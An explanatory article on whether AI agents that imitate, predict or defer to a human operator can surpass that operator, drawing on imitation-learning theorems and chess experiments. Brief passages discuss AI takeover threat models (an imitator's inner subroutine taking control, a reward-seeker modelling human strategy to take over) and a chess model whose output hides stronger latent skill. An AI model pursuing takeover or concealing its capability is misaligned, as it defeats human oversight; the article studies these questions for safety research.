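# Can an agent that learns from a human operator surpass that operator?

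## What does it mean to learn from a human operator and then surpass them?

In machine learning, an *agent* is a program that takes a sequence of actions and receives observations in return. Many agents learn a task from a person who already performs it, such as a driver or a chess player. The agent may copy what the person does, learn to predict it, or ask the person for help while trying to get a high score. That person is the *operator*, also called a mentor, advisor, demonstrator, expert or teacher in papers on the subject.

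Models trained to imitate people can outperform them, though it is hard to see where the better performance could come from if everything an agent knows about acting comes from one person. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained chess models on the games of players below a rating cap, and some of the models outplayed everyone in the records. The paper describes the natural expectation that a model trained only to reproduce human choices will at best match a human expert. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) starts from the same puzzle in language models, which learn to mimic people yet show abilities beyond those of any one person.

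As early as 1950, Scientific American's *To Beat a Computer at Chess, Prevent It from Learning* suggested that a chess machine "might well defeat the program designer". But the designer gives such a machine the rules of the game, which determine who has won however badly the designer plays. An agent that only watches a person move pieces has no standard of success independent of that person's play.

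### Policies, values and beliefs

The terms used here come from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which agents learn from numerical scores. At each step, the agent takes an action and receives an observation and a *reward*, a number between 0 and 1 that scores the latest result. The *history* is the record of all actions, observations and rewards so far.

A person can enter the rewards or a program can compute them. Either way the source of the rewards is the *reward-giver*, who need not be the operator. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019), in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, give the two jobs to different people. A mentor picks actions when the agent asks for them, while a second person sits in a sealed room with the computer and types in the rewards. (Confusingly, their word for the second person is "operator".)

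A *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of each action for every possible history. The operator has a policy too, even if nobody could write it down. The *value* of a policy is the total reward one should expect from following it from a given point on. For an agent that runs forever, the total needs some weighting to stay finite. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, use a discount factor γ, at least 0 and less than 1, and define value as the expectation of

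(1 − γ)(r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …),

where r₁ is the next reward, r₂ the one after it, and so on. The factor (1 − γ) rescales the sum so that it lies between 0 and 1.

Cohen and Hutter also give a toy example simple enough to check every idea against. The operator has two actions, heads and tails, and picks one at each step by flipping a fair coin. Heads earns a reward of 1 and tails earns 1/2, so the operator averages ½ × 1 + ½ × ½ = 0.75 per step. Because this average is the same at every step, the value of the operator's policy is also 0.75, whatever γ is. A policy of always playing heads has a value of 1.

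The agent does not start out knowing any of this. A *world-model* is a hypothesis about how observations and rewards follow from actions, for instance "heads gives a reward of 1 and tails gives a reward of 1/2". The agent begins with a *prior*, which is a probability for each world-model it considers. It uses Bayes' rule to turn the prior into a *posterior*, multiplying each model's prior probability by the probability that model assigned to what happened, then rescaling so that the results add up to 1. It can do the same with hypotheses about the operator's policy, using only the steps at which the operator chose the action.

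Suppose the agent gives probability 1/2 to "the operator flips a fair coin" and 1/2 to "the operator always plays heads". Three heads in a row have probability 1/8 under the first hypothesis and 1 under the second, so after seeing them the agent lowers its probability for the fair coin to 1/9. A single tails then raises it to 1. If the agent had given the fair coin a prior of zero, no number of flips could have raised it, because zero times anything is zero. For this reason, the theorems of both papers assume *prior support*, meaning that the true world-model and the operator's true policy both start with a probability above zero. Cohen and colleagues suggest meeting this assumption by including every computable hypothesis, and accept that the resulting algorithm requires far too much computation to run.

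### Three ways to use an operator

The simplest way to learn from an operator is to copy them. Yudkowsky (2016), in *Imitation-based agent*, contrasts the usual loop of observing, predicting and acting with a loop whose output is "the behavior that matches as closely as possible what a reference human would do". A *faithful copy* matches the operator exactly, taking each action with the same probability as the operator would. In the coin game it plays heads half the time and averages 0.75. It doesn't favor heads, even though heads gives twice the reward, because reward plays no part in how it chooses.

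Imitation is less clearly separate from reward-seeking than it looks, because real copies are never exact. Christiano observes in *Against mimicry* that an imperfect copy's behaviour depends on how the system approximates what it cannot reproduce exactly. The obvious remedy, he writes, is to go back to maximizing something, such as a rater's score for how well an action reproduces the intended one, but an agent that does this is already partly a reward-seeker.

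A second approach is to predict the operator's actions and then alter the prediction before acting on it. A standard way to do this is to lower a generative model's *temperature*, a setting that, when lowered, shifts probability toward the outputs the model already rates most likely. At the extreme, the result is a *most-likely-action copy*, which always takes the action it predicts the operator is most likely to take. For the coin-flipping operator, the two actions tie, and under the tie-breaking rule of Zhang and colleagues the copy also chooses evenly between them. Otherwise, the copy amplifies whatever tendency the operator has, good or bad. If the operator plays heads 51% of the time, the copy always plays heads and earns 1. If the operator plays heads 49% of the time, the copy always plays tails and earns 0.5, which is worse than the operator's 0.745.

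The remaining approach gives the agent a reward to pursue and uses the operator as a source of help. Cohen and Hutter let their agent hand any decision to a mentor, who then picks the action. This is called *deferral*. Agents that ask for help usually do so when they are uncertain about something. In the coin game, an agent that has watched the operator play each side once, and knows that the payoffs are fixed, can play heads from then on without further help. The operator either didn't know or didn't care that heads was better, so the improvement has to come from the rewards. The operator's contribution was to demonstrate both actions.

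Current practice combines these approaches. Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2025), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, describe all the leading language models as reward-seeking agents that are penalized for straying from a "base policy", which is purely a predictor. The prediction of human text thus restrains the pursuit of reward.

### What "surpass" can mean

The claim that an agent will match or surpass its operator can mean any of four things, and proving one often doesn't prove another.

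*Matching in the limit* means that any shortfall in the agent's value, compared with the operator's, approaches zero over time. Cohen and colleagues prove a theorem of this form, which they call "Human-Level Intelligence", for a reward-seeking agent with a mentor. For any margin, however small, the agent falls short of the mentor by more than that margin only finitely many times, with probability 1. That could still be a billion times, and the theorem gives no bound on when the last one occurs. The comparison also starts from the agent's current situation. If the agent has already broken something, matching the mentor means only doing as well as the mentor would with the thing broken.

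*Matching with a bound on total loss* quantifies the reward an agent loses while learning. This loss, called *regret*, is measured against a stated reference policy and depends heavily on which policy is chosen. Suppose an agent plays tails 100 times and then switches to heads for good. By the time it switches, it has lost an expected 25 points relative to the operator, which it wins back over the next 100 steps. It has also lost 50 points relative to a policy of always playing heads, and it never recovers those.

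An agent can match the operator in the limit without having bounded regret. If its shortfall at step *t* is 1/*t*, the shortfall shrinks toward zero, but the total loss exceeds 14 after a million steps and keeps growing without bound. Regret bounds are also harder to get. Cohen and Hutter credit Vanessa Kosoy (2019) with a regret bound for an agent that has an expert mentor and a finite list of world-models, one of them true, in a setting where the next state depends only on the current state and action. They note that regret bounds are impossible in fully general environments because of *traps*, situations from which the agent can never recover the lost reward.

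*Strictly exceeding the operator* means that the agent ends up ahead by a gap that does not close. Neither of the matching claims implies this, since an agent that earns 0.75 forever in the coin game satisfies both. Matching and exceeding are easy to confuse because the people who prove matching theorems often expect much more. Cohen and colleagues expect their agent's reward to be "vastly superhuman", because no person comes close to learning everything that their own observations could teach them. They suggest that, given enough relevant data, the agent could propose groundbreaking cancer research even if its mentor had no great talent for the subject. They rightly label this speculation. Cohen and Hutter prove that their later agent ends up playing heads more than half the time in the coin game, but they argue only informally that it would outperform a human mentor in a complex environment.

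*Approaching the best possible policy*, or *asymptotic optimality*, is the strongest of the four in terms of where the agent ends up. In the coin game it means approaching a value of 1. An agent that settled on playing heads 60% of the time would earn 0.8, which is more than the operator earns but well short of the best. If the operator already acts perfectly, an agent can approach the best policy without surpassing the operator. Asymptotic optimality is the only performance result for general environments that Cohen and Hutter know of that is stronger than their own matching theorem. They do not want it, because they showed in separate work that it rules out safe behaviour.

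All four claims also need to specify whom the agent surpasses, because the data may come from more than one person. Suppose the coin game has a second operator, who plays heads 90% of the time and so earns 0.95. The two people now average 0.85. An agent that copies one of them at random at each step plays heads 70% of the time and also earns 0.85. It beats the first operator, matches the average and loses to the second. Zhang and colleagues use the term "transcendence" only when the model's average reward exceeds that of the best expert who produced the data. With only one operator, the average and the best are the same, so surpassing either means surpassing that person.

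An agent may also surpass any one person in breadth without surpassing specialists in skill. A language model that knows some law and some Portuguese cookery may have a range that no single person has, and still be worse at law than a lawyer and at cooking than a cook.

### Why alignment researchers care

Alignment research studies how to make AI systems act as people intend. In that field, an operator's behaviour is valuable for its own sake, because people are in certain respects safe. In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter argue that no human has ever gained total control over humanity, and that very few people who did would accept human extinction. A program that did both would be a terrible imitation of a person, and an advanced imitator should be a good one. The argument depends on that last premise, which other researchers have disputed, mostly with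 scenarios in which a subroutine inside the imitator takes over its behaviour. In the version published in *AI Magazine*, Cohen and Hutter (2025) examine six such objections and reject them all.

An agent that can never do better than its operator may not be very useful. It can save the operator's time, and many copies can run at once, but it will not solve problems that the operator cannot. Cohen and Hutter ask why anyone would build their cautious reward-seeker instead of a plain imitator, which could also be expected to reach the mentor's level and to need the mentor less and less. They answer that the reward-seeker might plausibly outperform some mentors by a significant amount.

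To surpass the operator, the agent has to act differently, and each difference removes some of the reassurance that came from resembling the operator. In the coin game, the operator often plays heads, but would play it a hundred times in a row only about once in 10³⁰ attempts. That streak is better than anything the operator can expect to achieve.

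## Can a faithful copy perform better than the person it copies?

On average it cannot, and the proof is short. The expected reward of a single decision is the probability of each action multiplied by the reward for that action, added up over all the actions. In the coin game that comes to

p(heads) × 1 + p(tails) × ½.

The game fixes the rewards, so an agent's policy affects this sum only through the two probabilities. A faithful copy has the operator's probabilities and therefore the operator's sum. The same is true of longer tasks, where the probability of any particular history is the product of the chances that the agent takes each action and the chances that the world responds as it does. If the copy matches the operator's action probabilities, every history is exactly as likely under the copy as under the operator, so their policies have the same value. Either one may still do better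 than the other on a given day by luck.

Zhang and colleagues prove a version of this for data from several people. In their set-up, chance picks one of *k* experts to answer each question, with every expert equally likely. The learner sees unlimited data and minimizes *cross-entropy*, a penalty that is smallest when the learner's probabilities equal the frequencies in the data. It therefore ends up with the average of the experts' policies. Because expected reward is linear in the probabilities, the reward of the average policy is the average of the experts' rewards:

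R(copy) = (R₁ + R₂ + … + Rₖ)/k ≤ the largest of R₁, …, Rₖ.

Their theorem covers single answers, but a copy that remembers its whole history gains nothing from a longer task. After a few moves typical of the second expert, it assigns a higher probability to the second expert being the one playing, and it continues in that style. This produces the same distribution of histories as picking an expert at random at the start and letting that expert play the whole task, so the value is again the experts' average.

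The proof requires every expert to be equally likely to answer every question. Suppose a lawyer gets 90% of legal questions right and 50% of cookery questions, and a cook does the reverse. On an even mix of questions, each scores 70%. If each answers half the questions on both subjects, a copy of their combined answers also scores 70%. If the lawyer answers only the legal questions and the cook only the cookery questions, an exact copy of the data scores 90%. Zhang and colleagues note that dropping the equal-chances assumption might allow a copy to beat its best expert, and leave the analysis to future work. The whole gain in this example comes from the experts choosing to divide the questions by subject, which a single operator cannot do.

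*An AI Which Imitates Humans Can Beat Humans* (2023) describes five ways an AI that learns from human answers could do better than humans. The first relies on noise in those answers. People answer the same question differently, and a model might consistently give the average answer. But that model would not be a faithful copy, because a faithful copy's answers would vary as much as people's do.

### How small errors add up

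Real copies are not exact, and in a long task one mistake can lead to more. The standard way to train a copy is *behaviour cloning*, in which a model is trained on recordings of the operator at work to predict the operator's action in each situation. A careful driver stays near the middle of the lane, so the recordings contain hardly any examples of steering back from the verge. A copy that drifts onto the verge will therefore probably make another mistake.

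Suppose a task has 100 steps, each worth up to 1 point, and a copy errs with probability 0.001 per step in the situations the operator visits. The copy makes 0.1 errors per run on average. If one error can spoil the whole run, it can lose up to 100 points, so the expected loss can be as high as 0.1 × 100 = 10 points. If errors spoil only the steps that come after them, the loss is closer to 5 points. In general, the bound is T²ε for a task of length T and a per-step error rate ε. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) credits Ross and Bagnell with showing that losses can grow this fast even in a world with only three states.

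One remedy is to let the copy act while the operator watches and labels each situation with the right action. The copy then trains on its own mistakes and learns to recover from them. If the copy loses about one point recovering from each error, the expected loss in the example drops to 0.1 × 1 = 0.1, or Tε in general. But this takes the operator's time, and it doesn't help where recovery is impossible, as when the car has gone over a cliff.

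Foster and colleagues show that part of the problem comes from the loss used to train the copy. Counting wrong predictions treats every step separately. *Log loss* is −log *p* at each step, where *p* is the probability the copy gave to the operator's actual action. Summed over a run, it equals minus the logarithm of the probability the copy gave to the operator's entire sequence of actions, so minimizing it fits whole runs.

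Their guarantee assumes an operator who always does the same thing in the same situation, and a finite list of N candidate policies that includes the operator's. After training on n recorded runs, with probability at least 1 − δ, the copy falls short of the operator by at most

8R ln(N/δ)/n,

where R is the largest total reward a run can bring. The length of the task does not appear. With 1,000 candidates, 10,000 runs and δ = 0.01, the shortfall is below 1% of R whether a run lasts a hundred steps or a million. If every step is worth up to 1 point, then R equals T, and the loss grows in proportion to the length, as it does with interactive correction. Longer runs give the copy more chances to err, but they also contain more examples of the operator's rule.

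That last point holds only if the operator uses one rule throughout. If the copy has to learn a separate rule for each step, ln N grows with T and the extra dependence on length returns. When each step is worth up to 1 point, it also returns if the operator acts partly at random, unless the operator can recover from slips with little loss, in roughly the sense above. This matters for human operators, because a person's actions will look random when the reasons for them are missing from the model's input.

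Foster and colleagues also tested the prediction on a simulated walking robot, with runs of 50 to 500 steps, and on an Atari game. The shortfall did not grow as runs got longer. The operators were programs trained by reinforcement learning, so the experiments don't show how well the result holds for people.

### Copying without a second chance

These bounds all assume that the task restarts, so the agent gets a new car after each crash. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) drops this assumption. Its imitator learns during a single run that never resets, with the operator available to take over.

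The imitator starts with a list of models of the operator, each with a prior probability, and updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule whenever the operator chooses an action. At each step, it ranks the models by posterior probability and keeps each one whose probability is at least a small fraction α of the combined probability of that model and all those ranked above it. It then takes each action with the lowest probability that any kept model assigns to it. These lowest probabilities usually add up to less than 1, and the imitator uses the remainder as its probability of asking the operator to act.

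In the coin game, suppose two models survive: "the operator flips a fair coin" and "the operator plays heads 90% of the time". The imitator plays each side with the lower of the two models' probabilities, 0.5 for heads and 0.1 for tails, and asks the operator with the remaining probability of 0.4. If the coin is fair, heads comes up with probability 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.7, counting the times the operator plays it. That is 1.4 times as often as the operator alone would play heads. As long as the true model is among those kept, this factor is never more than 1 + q for any action, where q is the probability of asking, so an action the operator would never take has probability zero from the first step.

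Cohen and colleagues prove that the true model stays on the kept list forever with probability at least 1 − α/w, where w is its prior probability. They also prove that the sum of q³ over all time has a finite expected value. The imitator may therefore keep asking indefinitely, but less and less often, and its action probabilities converge to the operator's. Their main theorem is that if an event would have been extremely unlikely with the operator in charge, it is also unlikely with the imitator in charge, as long as the true model stays on the list and the world responds to an action the same way whoever chose it.

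In a simulated demonstration, a travel agent chooses restaurant features for three fussy clients. A client quits once the recommendations look 100 times more likely under someone else's tastes than under the client's own. The imitator starts with about half a million models of the agent. Each of the 20 runs has 32,768 steps, roughly 12,000 of which involve a request. The imitator asks for help about 487 times per run on average, and no client quits.

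The theorem guarantees far less than this. With equal priors, the bound on the sum of q³ in this example is about 2 × 10⁵⁰, although the sum can't exceed 32,768 over the run. Cohen and colleagues call the dependence on α "unfortunate" and don't know whether anyone can improve it. They also assume that the operator's true policy is on the list, which they accept is often unrealistic, and they have no general method for choosing α.

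The theorem on events applies to good events as well as bad ones. If the operator would almost never find a cure for some disease, the imitator will almost never find one either.

### When the machine cannot do what the person does

An operator can be outside the list because the machine lacks some of the person's abilities. In Christiano's example, a robot learns to stack blocks by copying a person who succeeds 95% of the time, in about 3 seconds, and otherwise knocks the pile over. The robot needs 10 seconds to stack the blocks, but it can knock them over just as the person does.

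If the robot's goal is to match the person's behaviour as often as possible, it should knock the pile over every time. That matches the person in 5% of trials, whereas stacking slowly never does. Christiano points out that other natural measures of similarity lead to the same result, including how hard it is to tell the robot from the person. Log loss also leads to this result. Because the robot can't stack in 3 seconds, the penalty for those demonstrations is infinite whatever it does, and the only demonstrations it can fit better are the failures. The robot therefore never stacks successfully, while the person succeeds 95% of the time. The user wants slow, successful stacking, which the person never demonstrates.

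Cohen replied in the comments on *Just Imitate Humans?*, a forum post that proposes recording a group of people at a computer and running many fast imitations of them. He grants that an imitator can fail in this way when it has too little data or approximates ideal prediction badly. But he argues that it will learn every human ability it is capable of learning, and that the complaint that it should simply solve the task "is just a wish for safe AGI" (artificial general intelligence).

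The reply is stronger for his household than for Christiano's robot, because every action in the household is a keystroke, and a computer can produce any keystroke a person can. But the computer may still be unable to work out which key the person would press, in which case Christiano's problem still applies.

Christiano also considers operators who aren't very good at the task. He suggests giving the operator an AI assistant and training a second AI to copy the pair. The ceiling is then the performance of the assisted operator.

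Commenters in the same thread also dispute how difficult imitation is. One argues that a reward-seeker can model people only as closely as its task requires. An imitator has to reproduce everything that shows up in the operator's behaviour, including biases and stray memories set off by a picture, because nobody knows which parts of a person it can safely leave out. On this view, a dangerous reward-seeker could arrive well before a safe and capable imitator.

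Cohen answers that an imitator has to model people only in the situations they will face. If the household's job is to watch videos for suspicious activity, the imitator never has to work out how the same people would run a spy agency. A reward-seeker, by contrast, has to consider what would happen under many plans it never carries out.

He concedes that chess takes far less data and intelligence to learn from reward than by modelling a human player, and that driving takes somewhat less. He doesn't concede this for taking over the world, where he thinks a reward-seeker would also need a good model of human strategy. That seems right, but most useful tasks are more like chess or driving in this respect. Log loss penalizes failing to predict a spelling mistake as much as failing to predict a decisive move, provided the two were equally surprising. An imitator with a fixed budget will therefore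 use some of its capacity to predict spelling mistakes.

### Predicting a person takes different skills from being one

Yudkowsky sees all this detail as a reason to expect more than human ability. People make errors when they write, but a language model trains to predict those errors, and predicting someone's mistake can take more understanding than making it. He also points out that a lot of text isn't spontaneous speech. The model has to predict a paragraph one word after another even if it took a week to write.

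Predicting text can be harder than writing it. Someone who picks two large prime numbers can write down their product, followed by the primes, after a single multiplication. Predicting the primes from the product requires factoring it, which is enormously harder. A perfect predictor would therefore need an ability that the writer doesn't. This doesn't tell us how good any actual predictor is, since a model can greatly lower its average loss on easier text without ever learning to factor.

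Even a perfect predictor's output may not show its skill. Yudkowsky compares it to an actress who knows a character well enough to guess the character's mistakes and then performs them. She may make far fewer mistakes herself, but the audience sees the character's. Similarly, a perfect predictor of a weak chess player plays weak chess when used as a faithful copy. The linearity argument depends only on the probabilities of the moves, not on how much intelligence went into computing them.

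If a writer chooses some primes and writes their product followed by the factors, a perfect predictor of that text must be able to factor the product without being told the primes. Given a new product whose factors nobody knows, the predictor would write the factors. The writer could do that only for products of primes they had chosen themselves. The predictor would outperform the writer on the new product because it had learned to match what the writer could do with private information.

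In practice, private information more often hurts the copy. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) describes a trader who can tell whether a stock will rise or fall and always profits. A model that sees only the trades learns that buying and selling are equally common and that both lead to profit. When it trades, it picks at random and loses half the time, but still predicts a profit. Douglas and colleagues credit earlier work by Ortega and others with identifying this failure, called an *auto-suggestive delusion*.

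Their own contribution concerns asking a model for a successful outcome. A user can train a predictor on games, each labelled with its result, then ask it to continue a game labelled as a win. This is no longer faithful copying, because the labels carry information about reward.

In their example, a player chooses a diamond or a heart in each of three rounds. Three diamonds always win. Starting with a heart wins half the time, whatever follows, and any other sequence loses. The players in the training data choose at random, so they win 3/8 of their games. Only a third of their wins start with a diamond, because most players who start with a diamond later choose a heart and lose. When given the label "win", the predictor therefore starts with a diamond only a third of the time, even though it would always follow that diamond with two more.

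The predictor wins 1/3 × 1 + 2/3 × 1/2 = 2/3 of its games. That is much better than the players it learned from, but a perfect score is possible. It falls short because it chooses its first card as if one of the random players would choose the rest, a fault Douglas and colleagues call *predictor-policy incoherence*.

They prove that repeatedly retraining the model on its own games and their results removes the fault in the limit. In the card game, the model's share of wins rises from 2/3 to 3/4, then 5/6, then 9/10. If the model copied the random players without using the results, it would still win 3/8 of its games.

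## When does filtering out an operator's errors make the copy better?

A faithful copy performs as well as the operator. A copy that always takes the operator's most common action in each situation filters out the less common ones. Whether this makes it better than the operator depends on how the operator's mistakes are distributed.

Suppose that in most situations the operator takes the right action 60% of the time and each of two wrong actions 20% of the time. These errors are *scattered*, meaning no single mistake is as common as the right action, so the copy is right every time. In the remaining situations, a share *s* of the total, the operator takes the same wrong action 70% of the time and the right one 30% of the time. This error is *systematic*. The copy makes it every time, losing the 30% of cases the operator gets right.

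The copy is therefore right in a share 1 − s of all cases, and the operator is right in

0.6(1 − s) + 0.3s = 0.6 − 0.3s.

The copy outperforms the operator as long as s, the share of situations that bring out the systematic error, is below 4/7, or about 57%. When s is 1/5, the copy scores 80% and the operator 54%. When s is 3/5, the copy scores 40% and the operator 42%. Filtering helps less when the operator is more careful. If the operator is right 90% of the time in ordinary situations, the copy outperforms the operator only when s is below 1/4.

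The operator's records don't show which kind of error is present, because an action that the operator takes 70% of the time looks the same in the data whether it is right or wrong. Filtering therefore assumes that the operator chooses the right action more often than any particular wrong one. It also treats all variation as error, sometimes wrongly. A good rock-paper-scissors player varies their choices on purpose, and a copy that always played that person's slight favourite would lose to anyone who noticed.

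### Lowering the temperature

A copy can also filter partially. The usual method raises every probability to the power 1/τ, where τ is the temperature, then rescales the results to add up to 1. At τ = 1 nothing changes. At τ = 0.5, a split of 60/20/20 becomes roughly 82/9/9, and at τ = 0.25 it becomes 98/1/1. Systematic errors grow in the same way, so a wrong action's probability rises from 70% to 84% at τ = 0.5. A moderate temperature sometimes beats both extremes. At the break-even point of s = 4/7, the operator and the most-likely-action copy both score about 43%, while a copy at temperature 0.5 scores 44%.

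Zhang and colleagues prove that copies at every sufficiently low temperature beat the best expert in their data if and only if the most-likely-action copy does. As the temperature falls, a copy's expected reward approaches that of the most-likely-action copy, so if the most-likely-action copy is strictly ahead of the best expert, copies at temperatures close enough to zero are ahead too. Their proofs use a slightly different formula, which weights an action of probability q by exp(q/τ), but both formulas approach the most-likely-action copy as τ falls to zero, and the proofs rely only on that limit.

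This condition is exact, but we can't tell from it when choosing the most likely action is good enough. Zhang and colleagues answer that for two kinds of data. In the first, a single expert knows the best action but is careless, picking at random from all the actions with probability ρ and taking the best one otherwise. The random picks fall equally on every action, so the best action always has the highest probability, and a copy that takes the most likely action is perfect for any ρ below 1. With ten possible actions and ρ = 0.99, the copy is always right even though the expert is right only 10.9% of the time.

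So an agent can surpass its only operator by watching, without ever seeing a reward, but only under demanding assumptions. The learner is assumed to have unlimited data. In this example, the expert takes the right action with probability 10.9% and each wrong action with probability 9.9%, and a real learner would need thousands of observations of the same situation to detect that difference. The careless expert is also assumed to be equally likely to make any mistake, which is a poor description of most people.

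In the other case, several experts are each perfect in one area and guess at random elsewhere. With five experts, five equally common areas and ten possible answers to each question, the expert who knows the answer gives it, and each of the other four guesses it a tenth of the time. The right answer therefore makes up 28% of the data and each wrong answer 8%. A copy that always picks the most likely action gets everything right, while each expert scores 28%. But if the four non-experts share a misconception and give the same wrong answer in place of more than a quarter of their guesses, that answer becomes more common than the right one, and the copy gives it.

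Zhang and colleagues describe low-temperature sampling as an implicit majority vote among the people in the data, though the answer with the most votes wins even without a majority, and each person can split their vote. This can filter out errors that each person makes consistently, if different people make different errors. Suppose one player makes bad move A 60% of the time and the good move 40% of the time, while another makes bad move B 60% of the time and the good move 40%. A copy that always picks the most likely move would always be wrong if trained on either player alone. In their combined data, the good move has a 40% share and each bad move has 30%, so a copy trained on both would always be right.

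### Chess models trained on weak players

Zhang and colleagues tested the theory with games from Lichess, an online chess site. They trained neural networks with 50 million parameters on games whose players had ratings of up to 1000, 1300 or 1500. The networks learned to predict the next character in the text of each game. They got no picture of the board, no rules and no player ratings. Each game's result comes at the end of its text, so a network can't use it to predict the moves.

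The ratings use Glicko-2, which estimates a player's strength and a margin of error from results against rated opponents. The chess models played against Stockfish, a strong chess program with adjustable levels. To rate Stockfish itself, the researchers had levels 1, 3 and 5 play several hundred games against Maia bots, networks trained to imitate human players of known ratings. Those levels were rated 1552, 1842 and 2142. Each chess model then played 100 games against each level, and lost any game in which it failed to produce a legal move in five attempts.

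At a temperature of 0.001, where a model almost always plays its most likely move, the models capped at 1000 and 1300 both reached ratings of about 1500, though the paper elsewhere gives the first a rating closer to 1450. At 1450, that model would have a 450-point lead over the best player in its data, which corresponds to an expected score of roughly 93% against that player. The model capped at 1500 did not exceed the highest rating in its data, and no model did so without a low temperature.

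To find out where the improvement came from, the researchers took 100 games by the model capped at 1000 and used Stockfish to estimate the chance of winning after each move. They compared each move with 100 alternatives sampled at temperature 1. The low temperature raised the estimated chance of winning by an average of 2.15 percentage points per move, and by more than 5 points in some positions. The model played the move Stockfish rated best 29.6% of the time, up from 22.6%.

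Those figures suggest that the model blunders less but still misses the best move most of the time. A weak player may play sensibly for most of a game and then give away a queen. If different players blunder in different ways, no single blunder gets many votes.

Zhang and colleagues think the third model failed because its data was less diverse. They measured how much players disagreed about the next move on a scale from 0 (everyone makes the same move) to 1 (every legal move is equally common). Disagreement fell as the rating cap rose. They suggest that a player rated 1000 resembles a player rated 1500 who makes random errors, but that a player rated 1500 does not resemble an error-prone player rated 2000.

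This is plausible, but three models are too few to establish it. The measure covers only positions with more than 100 recorded moves, which are mostly openings and endgames, and it counts any disagreement, whether or not the errors cancel out. The two successful models also ended up near the same rating despite their different caps. The results would look much the same if 1500 were the highest rating a network of this size could reach by learning from move text.

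The paper also reports a simulation in which five experts classify points using distorted versions of the correct rule. The copy beat the best expert when the distortions were large and the temperature was low. But larger distortions make the experts worse as well as more varied, so this simulation doesn't isolate the effect of diversity either. In another test, lower temperatures improved several language models' scores on a reading-comprehension benchmark. That test didn't compare the models with the people who wrote their training text.

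The theory also assumes that the copy meets the same situations in use as in training. In chess, almost every position after about move 15 is new, so the model has to generalize. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) tested whether adversarial move sequences could make models trained on Lichess games play illegal moves. The models seemed surprisingly robust after familiar openings, but the attacks succeeded significantly more often after each player had made 10, 20 or 30 random legal moves. Choosing the model's most probable move is of little use in positions where its estimates are unreliable.

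A low temperature may also leave much of a model's skill unused. *Playing Dumb* (2026) studies a chess model that simulates players at 11 skill levels. The researchers trained a small add-on network to identify the best move from the model's internal state while it simulated the strongest players, and the add-on also worked when the model simulated weaker ones. This fits Yudkowsky's point that a good predictor of weak play may be stronger than its output. But training the add-on requires knowing which moves are best, and records of weak play don't include that information.

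Zhang and colleagues caution that removing errors is not evidence that a model can find solutions a human expert could not devise.

### Denoising, selection and generalization

A false belief about a fact is usually more stable than a blunder at chess, and many people may share it. Abreu and colleagues study what a model can learn from a group of people with such beliefs. They take the structure of a database of facts, replace the names with fictional ones, and simulate experts who each know part of this invented world. The experts write short paragraphs of facts, and the researchers train a language model on the paragraphs and test it on the true facts. They distinguish three ways the model can beat every expert.

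*Skill denoising* again relies on the implicit vote. In one test, each expert had a 20% chance of knowing any given fact and otherwise held a randomly chosen false belief. A model trained on 100 such experts answered over 80% of questions correctly when it always gave its most likely answer, but its accuracy stayed close to the experts' 20% at temperature 1. The most likely answer was usually correct because, for a typical fact, about 20 experts agree on the truth while the other 80 are spread over many falsehoods. A model trained on a single expert would still score only about 20% by giving its most likely answer, because each expert repeats the same false beliefs.

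*Skill selection* can overcome errors that people share. If nine people in ten hold the same false belief, a vote confirms it. But the truth can still be the most common answer in the data if each informed person writes about the topic more than nine times as often as each misinformed one. Abreu and colleagues prove a necessary condition for a copy of two experts, a and b, to beat both of them. The average over test questions of

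(rₐ − r_b) × (gₐ − g_b)

must be above zero. Here rₐ and r_b are the experts' expected rewards on a question, and gₐ and g_b are the shares of the answers to it that each of them supplies. In other words, the better expert on a question should tend to be the one who answers it.

The lawyer and the cook from the previous section are each right 90% of the time in their own subject and 50% in the other's. If each supplies three quarters of the answers in their own subject, the product is 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 for every question. Without filtering, a faithful copy of the data scores 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.5 = 80%, against 70% for either person alone. However, a positive product doesn't guarantee that the copy beats both people. If the lawyer were better at both subjects and gave most of the answers in both, the product would still be positive, but the cook's answers would lower the copy's score below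 the lawyer's.

In the experiments on selection, each expert knew only 1% or 10% of the facts overall. With enough experts, the model reached near-perfect accuracy, and it did better the more the experts kept to what they knew. Real writers may be less selective than these experts. Even in the least selective setting, an expert with full knowledge of an area was five times as likely to write down a fact from it as an expert with none.

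Chess offers some evidence that keeping experts separate can help. *Mixture of Masters* (2026) describes a chess model made of several parts, each fine-tuned on one grandmaster's games, and a mechanism that chooses which parts to use. It played better than models of the same size and design whose parts were trained on randomly shuffled games. Its strength peaked with two active parts and fell as more were activated. The comparison is between models, so it doesn't show that the combination can beat any of the grandmasters.

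*Skill generalization* covers questions that no expert can answer alone. One expert might know who wrote a book and another where that writer was born, so neither can say where the book's author was born. Abreu and colleagues trained a one-billion-parameter model on individual facts and on 80,000 examples of combinations that a single expert knew. On combinations that crossed areas of expertise, the model scored 34%, compared with 20% for a simple guessing rule. Stating the individual facts in more varied wording raised the model's score to 37%.

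The score rose above 60% when the model wrote out the intermediate step, the author's name. Abreu and colleagues point out that each step is then a question some expert can answer, so the task becomes one of selection. Filtering alone would not have helped with the original question, since no expert answers it.

### Formulas that imitate human judges

With a single operator, there are no other people's answers to choose from, so the gain from filtering has to come from removing that person's own inconsistency. In *Man Versus Model of Man*, Goldberg (1970) measured this using the ratings of 29 clinical psychologists who had judged whether 861 psychiatric patients were psychotic or neurotic. The psychologists saw only each patient's 11 scores on a standard personality questionnaire. For each psychologist, Goldberg found the weighted sum of the 11 scores that best predicted that person's ratings.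 He did not use the patients' real diagnoses to set the weights.

The formulas' diagnoses were slightly more accurate than those of the psychologists they imitated. On average, the psychologists' ratings had a correlation of 0.28 with the real diagnoses, and the formulas' ratings had a correlation of 0.31. (A correlation of 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one.) The formula was more accurate than its psychologist in 86% of comparisons. When Goldberg built each formula from only a tenth of the cases and tested it on the rest, it was still more accurate in 72% of comparisons.

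Goldberg derives the exact condition for this. The formula's correlation with the truth exceeds the judge's by

G·Rₑ·(1 − Rₛ) − C·√(1 − Rₑ²)·√(1 − Rₛ²).

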